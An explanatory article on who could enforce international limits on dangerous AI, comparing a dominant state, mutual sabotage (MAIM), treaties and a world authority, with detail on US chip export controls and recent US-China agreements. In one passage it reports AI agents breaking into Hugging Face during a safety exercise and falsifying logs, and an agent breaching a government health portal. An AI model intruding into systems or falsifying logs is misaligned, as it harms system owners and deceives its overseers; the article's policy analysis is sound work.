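# Who should enforce restrictions on dangerous AI: powerful states, a treaty or a world authority

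## What has to be enforced, and who could do it

An AI restriction is a binding limit on developing or running AI systems that governments judge dangerous. As of December 2026, no international restriction is in force. The researchers and politicians calling for one fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban ASI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But President Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

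There are four main ways to enforce such a ban. One dominant state or its alliance could impose it on others without their consent (hegemonic enforcement). Rival states could restrain each other by threatening to disable any project aimed at dominance (mutual sabotage). States could agree on rules and on responses to violations, and carry out the responses themselves (treaty enforcement). Or they could create a body with authority over them to inspect, make decisions and compel compliance in this field alone, with no state holding a veto (a world authority). A world authority would have much less power than a world government, which would have general powers and a monopoly on legitimate force.

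### What a restriction would cover

Proposals usually start with large training runs, in which a developer produces a model by running huge amounts of data through it. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. A cap on FLOP appeals to regulators because they can estimate the figure before the run begins by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the running time. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent of top speed for 90 days, carry out about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year unless someone lowers it.

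A run of that size needs thousands of specialised chips, so a government that knows where those chips are knows most of the places where a forbidden run could happen. Some proposals would therefore require chips to be registered or limit who may buy them, as US export controls already limit sales to China.

Restrictions on research are harder to enforce. They might forbid work on methods that make training much cheaper, or on AI systems that design their own successors, but a small team can do some of this work on modest hardware.

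The last activity to restrict is dangerous deployment, which means running a system whose abilities threaten others. Testing and deployment can be hard to tell apart. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A rule that covered only public release would not have applied to that incident. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

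### Why one violator might matter

Most laws work even when many people break them. A speed limit still saves lives if one driver in twenty ignores it. Supporters of a ban on ASI think the ban would be an exception, for two separate reasons.

One reason is loss of control. If a developer builds a system that nobody can control, people in the countries that kept the rule suffer along with people in the one that broke it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. His own remedy is to develop AI along a different path. The other reason is that whoever cheats may overtake those who comply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise projects tied to the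 Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and then disputes the fear behind his argument.

The first reason makes enforcement demanding because small risks from many projects add up. Suppose twenty projects could build the forbidden system, and each has a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Halving either each project's chance or the number of capable projects lowers the figure to about 18 percent, which is one argument for controlling chips as well as punishing cheats. These numbers are only illustrative, and real projects would not act independently, because a rumour that one state is cheating gives the rest a reason to cheat too.

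Many people reject the premise. Trump does not share the worry that AI could escape control and says nobody can hold back its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt, and they think that confining it to a few hands would make the world more fragile. Qian's objection concerns the race with China. She writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans still describe China as about to catch up, and nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

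The incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia are evidence that AI agents can get into systems without authorization, including a foreign government's, but they were far from catastrophic and do not settle the argument. How reliable enforcement must be depends on what a restriction forbids. Stopping most violators is still well worth doing if the danger is a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, but a single failure could be irreversible if the danger is ASI and the supporters are right about it.

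### The four tasks of enforcement

Enforcement involves four tasks: detecting a possible violation, judging whether it is one, choosing a response and carrying it out. Suppose states have capped the size of AI training runs, and a satellite photographs a large new building with its own power station in a remote valley. Noticing the building is detection. Someone must then judge whether it is being used for a forbidden training run, a permitted one or weather forecasting. If the run is forbidden, someone must choose between a warning, sanctions, a cyberattack and bombing, and someone must carry out the choice.

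| Task | Hegemonic enforcement | Mutual sabotage | Treaty enforcement | World authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The dominant state's intelligence services and allies | Each rival's intelligence services | Joint inspectors and members' own intelligence | The authority's inspectors |
| Judge | Its government | Each rival, for itself | The members, or a body they appoint | The authority |
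| Decide on a response | Its government | Each rival, for itself | The members, under rules they agreed beforehand | The authority, with no state's veto |
| Carry out | Its agencies and armed forces, with allies | Each rival's hackers or armed forces | The member states | The authority's staff, or states acting on its orders |

Under hegemonic enforcement and mutual sabotage, the government that makes an accusation also rules on it and punishes the accused. This is quick, but nobody independent checks whether the accusation is true, for example whether a suspected AI data centre is really a weather centre. Treaty enforcement divides these tasks among more parties, which gives both false and true accusations more chances to fail. Inspectors who find a secret data centre achieve nothing if the treaty's members cannot agree on what to do about it. A world authority could divide the tasks among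 separate offices, as a state divides them among police, courts and bailiffs, but only if its founders design it that way.

### Three tests

To compare the candidates one needs to know what would count as a good enforcer. Three tests cover most of the disagreement.

An arrangement is effective to the degree that it prevents the forbidden development everywhere, including by its own enforcers. A dominant state that shut down every foreign project and then built ASI itself would fail by this measure.

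Writers often confuse two senses of legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is the right to rule, while sociological legitimacy is the belief among the ruled that the ruler has that right. People may accept an enforcer that has no good claim to their obedience, or resist one that has an excellent claim.

Abuse means using the enforcer's powers for purposes other than enforcing the restriction. It can happen through capture, when a person, faction or state takes control of the enforcer for its own purposes. The worst outcome is lock-in, in which a regime becomes so secure that neither its subjects nor outsiders can remove it. This is a greater worry with an enforcer of an AI ban than with most police forces, because it might be the only organisation in the world with lawful access to the technology it denies to everyone else.

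An enforcement arrangement that does better on one test can do worse on another. If every powerful state can veto a response, none of them need fear that the enforcer will turn on it, which limits abuse. But each can then shield its own secret project, and these are the states most able to run one. Removing the veto makes enforcement more effective but creates a body that no single state can stop. Similarly, if a violator could finish within weeks, an enforcer that allows time for hearings and appeals would act too late, but one that strikes before hearing the evidence will sometimes strike the innocent. Inspectors who can enter any data centre will miss less, but they will also see the commercial and military secrets inside.

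Passing one test can sometimes help an enforcer pass another. Governments that accept an enforcer's right to rule have less reason to hide their own projects and more reason to report a neighbour's, so sociological legitimacy can make an enforcer more effective without giving it new powers.

### What exists in December 2026

Four existing instruments come closest to the subject, and under only one of them can anyone compel compliance.

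The United States and China agreed on the first during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They will hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. American documents call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not ASI. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other.

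Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system. Even then, the channel would help only with detection, and only when a government chose to report on itself, because neither can compel the other to respond. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can achieve given their present relationship.

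The Shenzhen understanding is looser still. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and the next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a more specific claim by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's foreign ministry spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but mentioned no particular limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat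 algoritmus*.

Washington has not said whether one officer's approval of a whole operation would count as human involvement or whether a commander must confirm every strike, a practical question raised in the same report. Without an answer, nobody could judge whether a violation had occurred, let alone punish one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, had made a narrower agreement that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

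More may follow soon. In early December 2026, Trump was about to meet Xi for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The American and Chinese militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though progress was slow and officials in Washington disagreed about it.

The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary commitment by companies. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* described: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The signatories accepted that it "may make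 sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now, the accord is not a law and provides for no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained.

On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which the White House announced (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they give nobody the power to make it act, because each company hires its own auditor and reviews its own compliance. The task force is also an odd candidate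 for a stricter role. It is headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its assignment, as iDNES.cz described it, is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps leading the world in AI.

The European Union can compel companies through its AI Act of 2024, which imposes duties on those that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many kinds of task) on the EU market. The duties are heaviest for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about a third of the total in the worked example above. Providers of these models must test them for serious dangers, reduce the dangers they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

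Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The EU therefore has somebody responsible for each of the four tasks of enforcement.

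These duties are binding law, but a company that meets them may train a model of any size. A developer can also escape the duties, and the Commission's power to enforce them, by keeping its model off the European market. The Act exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the secret government project that supporters of a ban on ASI fear most.

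## One dominant state or alliance as enforcer

The European Commission can act only against companies that offer their models in Europe. The United States can reach further, because almost every advanced AI chip depends on American designs, software or machinery. Several writers want the United States and its allies to use this dependence to keep other countries from building dangerous AI. American officials already use it to limit what Chinese companies can build.

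### The case for one enforcer

Supporters argue that agreements between equals are weak. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give whoever gets it first a decisive military advantage. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares this advantage to the one that let an American-led coalition destroy a large Iraqi army within weeks in 1991. He argues that with so much to gain, either party to a treaty could break out of it and race ahead, and each would fear that the other was about to. He proposes that the United States and its allies get ahead first and bargain afterwards. Once China could see that it had lost, they would offer to leave its government alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI if it accepted a non-proliferation regime.

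Aschenbrenner also thinks a long lead makes the leader's own work safer. Suppose the leader needs nine months to check that a new system is under control before using it to build the next one. If its rival is two months behind, the leader must skip most of the checks or lose first place. With an 18-month lead, it can finish them and still be nine months ahead.

Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calling it an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, until even its adversaries did better by joining than by competing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he again opposed selling chips to China, but warned that democratic governments could turn AI on their own citizens and said they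 should rule out mass surveillance at home. Chip controls also affect how far he thinks democracies can slow down, because holding China back lengthens their lead.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect the leading democracies to go on building more powerful AI. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposed the version that best fits an AI restriction. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), he called for the United States and its allies to commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and keeping states outside the group from undercutting the first two commitments. They would carry out the third partly by controlling who gets chips.

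All three plans need a country willing to pay for policing the rest, and hegemonic stability theory offers a reason to expect one. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s lasted so long because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Suppose enforcing an AI restriction costs $50 billion a year. A country that gains $200 billion a year from the added safety will pay the whole bill if it has to. Fifty countries that gain $4 billion each gain the same total, but none will pay the bill alone, and each may wait for the others to pay.

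Political scientists have disputed the theory since the 1980s. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can sustain cooperation after the dominant state declines. Duncan Snidal pointed out that a dominant state may force others to pay and keep most of the benefit. His point matters for AI because a government that thinks it can control superintelligence gains most from restricting everyone else. It gains from a universal restriction only if it also fears its own project.

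Supporters' best precedent is the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States helped to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building them by combining pressure with protection. But an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations warns that this system depends on trust in American guarantees. It predicts that if that trust goes, the next countries to rush to build nuclear weapons will be "newly orphaned friends of the U.S." rather than rogue states. Even a dominant state, then, seems to need a good deal of consent from its allies.

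### Russell and the atomic monopoly

The idea of turning a temporary lead into a permanent settlement is older than AI. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the Soviet Union to have them soon. He feared that a war between two nuclear powers would destroy civilisation. In "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", published that October in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he called for an international government strong enough to keep the peace. If the Soviet Union would not join willingly, he wanted the West to pressure it, even at the risk of war, though he thought it would almost certainly give way.

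By 1948 he was less hopeful, and wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He later denied having supported such threats, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had, and added that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have the bluff called. By then he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

The United States never issued Russell's ultimatum. It proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly. Russell was right that the monopoly would be short, but the nuclear war he expected to follow has not happened in the 77 years since. That is some evidence against starting a war to prevent a predicted danger, though the world may have been lucky. The episode also raises a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a rival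 about to lose may refuse the offer, and the leader must then decide whether to carry out its threat.

### How American chip controls reach foreign firms

Chip controls are much milder than an ultimatum, and they work because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, described that chain in Persuasion in June 2026. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build.

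The American government can regulate the foreign companies in this chain through the foreign direct product rule. If a factory abroad uses certain American technology, software or equipment to make a chip, American export law applies to the chip even if it never enters the United States. Few advanced factories can operate without American equipment. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, brought more foreign-made goods under its rules, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the law still applies when a foreign company builds a chip into another product, such as a server.

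Anyone sending a controlled chip to a restricted destination needs a licence, which BIS can grant, refuse or tie to conditions. BIS also requires chip factories to investigate their customers, to stop a Chinese designer from ordering forbidden chips under an innocent description. The factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres unless approved evidence shows otherwise.

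After delivery, American officials may ask to visit the buyer and confirm that the chips are where they should be, but they cannot force their way in. Since 2022, the United States has been able to tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block these visits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

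Violators face fines and, in criminal cases, up to 20 years in prison. A foreign company beyond the reach of American courts can still lose its suppliers, because BIS can put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that others may supply only with a licence.

Until recently these steps left a large gap because a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in another country. BIS itself had advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export. The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according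 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That is a strict limit for large training runs. Ten thousand chips could finish the example run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, while 750 similar chips would need 1,200 days, or more than three years. A Chinese company might try to rent several smaller clusters instead, so BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that operate as one.

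The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a company in Malaysia bought 2,000 H200s two years ago and rents 500 of them to a Chinese developer. If it now raises that to 800, it needs American permission, although no chip has moved. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to identify its customers, its supplier is presumed to know of a violation. BIS has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Together, these measures give the US government a say over who may use computers in foreign data centres it does not own.

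Its legal footing at home is less certain. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that BIS asked Congress for a law on remote access, then issued the rule even though the law has not passed. BIS also maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) mocks this claim, since companies had good reason to think renting was allowed.

### How well the controls have worked

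Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that officials cannot tell whether smuggling is a small problem or a large one.

One disputed case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia. It spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips within two years. It denies sending any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Commerce officials were criticised for failing to act against the company. The American government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, which suggests it does not trust the paperwork.

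Renting has probably mattered as much as smuggling. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, projected that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, as Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. If he is right, Chinese developers got around the controls by smuggling or renting. Even if the new rule ended all renting, China would keep roughly three quarters of its computing power, based on the institute's figures for this year.

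The United States also now lets China buy some of the chips it once withheld. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could export the H200, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds conditions, including checks on customers, testing in the United States and a cap on exports at half the volume sold to American buyers. According to Pillsbury (2026), the government takes a 25 percent fee. This gives the enforcer a financial reason to approve sales, which would be out of place in a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

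So far, China has placed few orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips instead and were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Both officials had reason to present the controls as a success. But if China is turning down legal H200s to build its own industry, the controls may be slowing it now while making it harder to restrain later.

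A single government does not always act quickly. Four years passed between the first big US chip controls, in October 2022, and the rule on remote access. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set licensing terms for the whole world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before it was enforced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of delays at the Commerce Department, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the remote access rule, which Nvidia lobbied against. Factions and companies with their own interests can stall a decision in a dominant state, much as member states can stall a treaty.

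China can also retaliate economically against enforcement. In September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and both governments then shelved their measures as part of a trade truce. In November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Asked that month about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said he did not want to "insult China just before you get there", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He has also suggested letting Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips in a few years, when newer models will have overtaken them.

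The US chip controls have had some success in preserving the American lead by making computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. They would not be enough by themselves to enforce a ban on superintelligence, because they leave a nuclear-armed state with a large and growing stock of chips, and because the United States has repeatedly traded away parts of the controls for other things it wanted.

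### Whether allies would go along

The United States needs help because it depends on Taiwan for most of the advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the lithography machines that make them. Since December 2025 it has been building a coalition called Pax Silica to protect technology supply chains. According to VOA (2026), the State Department announced on 15 November 2026 that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners are the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based.

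Pax Silica is the closest existing arrangement to Amodei's entente, although it includes Qatar and the Emirates, which are not democracies, and its declaration covers supply chains rather than limits on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that Beijing opposes closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

Singapore's position shows how uneasy such an alliance can be. One day after the State Department announced the declaration, BIS put Singapore on a list of five countries that present a higher risk of diversion and now need licences for advanced chips. The others are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Recipients with an American parent company do not need the licence if their suppliers report each month, so an American data centre in Singapore can get chips more easily than a Singaporean one next door. (The limit on renting to Chinese companies does apply to data centres that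 American companies run abroad.)

The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by sorting countries into three groups. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to American chips, embargoed countries would have had none, and dozens of states in between would have had national quotas. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates in the middle group. Three of those four have since signed the San Francisco Declaration. American partners were among those who protested against the rule before Washington abandoned it, which suggests that a dominant state can rank its partners only as long as they tolerate the ranking.

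### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government can act quickly when it has to deal with only one American company. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

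The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check its account because the government did not publish the letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that nearly all the public information was second-hand, though a US official confirmed the order. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

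The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

The episode gives some support to the case for hegemonic enforcement. One government noticed a possible danger, assessed it, chose a response and had two models offline the same day, which no treaty body could have done. But the same government made the accusation and ruled on it, and it kept its reasons secret. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this decision lacked a transparent process based on technical facts. The order also restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop developing them. If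 the company had been able to verify users' nationality, Americans would have kept their access.

### Would the leader restrict itself?

The main objection to a dominant enforcer is that it restricts others and exempts itself. American chip policy gives this objection considerable support, because the export rules do not limit how large a model an American company may train at home. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That is a legitimate aim for a national legislator, but it gives a Chinese official no reason to think that compliance would make China safer.

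Exempting the enforcer makes the restriction less effective as well as less fair. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that if the United States races for dominance, it might lose, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of what it has built. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so an open American bid to get there first could prompt China to start racing too. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps to bring that struggle about.

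Aschenbrenner could answer that China will race whatever the United States does, and that an American lead at least leaves time for safety work. The first claim is a guess about Chinese intentions, and Rendall and his colleagues make the opposite guess. The second depends on the leader using that time for safety. The chip controls don't oblige American companies to do so, and competition among them gives each a reason not to.

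A better reply is that the leader can bind itself first. This is O'Keefe's first commitment. Miotti goes further and wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, then work with other countries on an agreement to prevent it everywhere. Those countries could use export controls and sanctions against anyone who refused. Even a selfish government would have reason to support this if it believed that nobody can control superintelligence, because its own project would then threaten it as much as a foreign one. BIS could also base chip licences on whether the buyer's country has accepted the same limits as America, rather than on whether the buyer is Chinese.

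A state that restricts its own AI development first gives up some of its lead, and Amodei's argument about leads can be used to estimate how much. If the United States stopped and China was a year behind, China would catch up in a year. If chip controls halved China's speed, it would take two. The United States could therefore restrict itself for a while without falling behind, and for longer if the controls held, but not indefinitely unless China stopped too.

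Foreign governments would also have to believe that the restraint was real and would last, and recent experience gives them little reason to believe either. Washington abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within four months and went from presuming against H200 sales to collecting a fee on them. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than a Commerce Department rule, but a later Congress could still repeal it. Nor would any law reassure people who suspected a secret military project. Foreign inspectors in American data centres might reassure them, but a United States that admitted inspectors and accepted their findings would have moved a long way from hegemonic enforcement towards a treaty.

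## Rival states that threaten each other's projects

If a dominant state exempted itself from an AI ban, some of its rivals could still attack its data centres. Mutual sabotage relies on this threat, so no government has to be strong enough to police all the others, as long as each can stop a rival's bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this arrangement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he moved to Meta. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each superpower knew that a nuclear attack on the other would lead to its own destruction.

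### Why rivals would not sit still

Their argument starts from the fear that a state that alone possessed ASI could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promises to use the system peacefully, and if it lost control of the system, they would be in danger too. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three authors ask American readers to imagine that China is in the lead and close to building an AI that could improve itself. An American president would want to stop that project, and a Chinese leader would likewise want to stop an American one.

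Rivals also have the means to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all this would take considerable time and effort, which would make the projects less competitive.

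The strongest argument for MAIM is that it assumes China would try to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's plan for a dominant enforcer, as Rendall and colleagues observe, seems to assume that the United States could get there without China starting a preventive war, and this is the plan's weakest point. MAIM could also start without a new institution, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare ways to disrupt it.

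The threatened response starts with espionage to find out what the rival is building. If the project looks dangerous, hackers or insiders covertly sabotage it. If that fails, open cyberattacks follow, and then physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, a government could threaten things its rival values that have nothing to do with AI. To keep this from escalating into war, the three want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities, and eventually let others verify what happens inside them.

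Under MAD, a nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's project before it can succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since a developer who expects sabotage from someone has less reason to begin. But they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and an attack won't work as a warning if the rival mistakes it for a software bug.

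### Seeing the project

The threat works only if governments can detect a dangerous project, roughly agree on when it becomes intolerable, set it back by attacking it, and avoid starting a larger war. Critics have questioned all four conditions.

David Abecassis examined the first three in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, but Abecassis was giving only his own views. He wrote that plans to attack data centres rely on the assumption that outsiders can recognise some level of progress and stop a project there, before smarter-than-human systems exist.

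Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rivals would find this harder than the MAIM proposal admits. One reason, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that governments can count missiles and planes but not AI capability, which even the developers' own tests measure imprecisely. A satellite photograph cannot show whether the chips in a building are answering customers' questions or running AI systems that are designing their successors.

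Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not make MAIM a better enforcer, because a government cannot punish violations it cannot see. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, which they would otherwise have little motive to allow. This is plausible, but a state might instead respond by hiding its project.

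### Deciding when to act

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. Recursion matters to them because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if recursion proved too late. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank, saw no obvious point at which to attack and doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war.

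Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently destructive", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, while research can become automated gradually. Rendall and colleagues say that we are arguably already seeing the early stages of this, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If AI systems do 60 percent of a company's research this year, 75 percent next year and 90 percent the year after, no single increase looks like a reason for war. A company could get very close to full automation this way, and might keep a few human researchers on the payroll to avoid officially reaching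 it.

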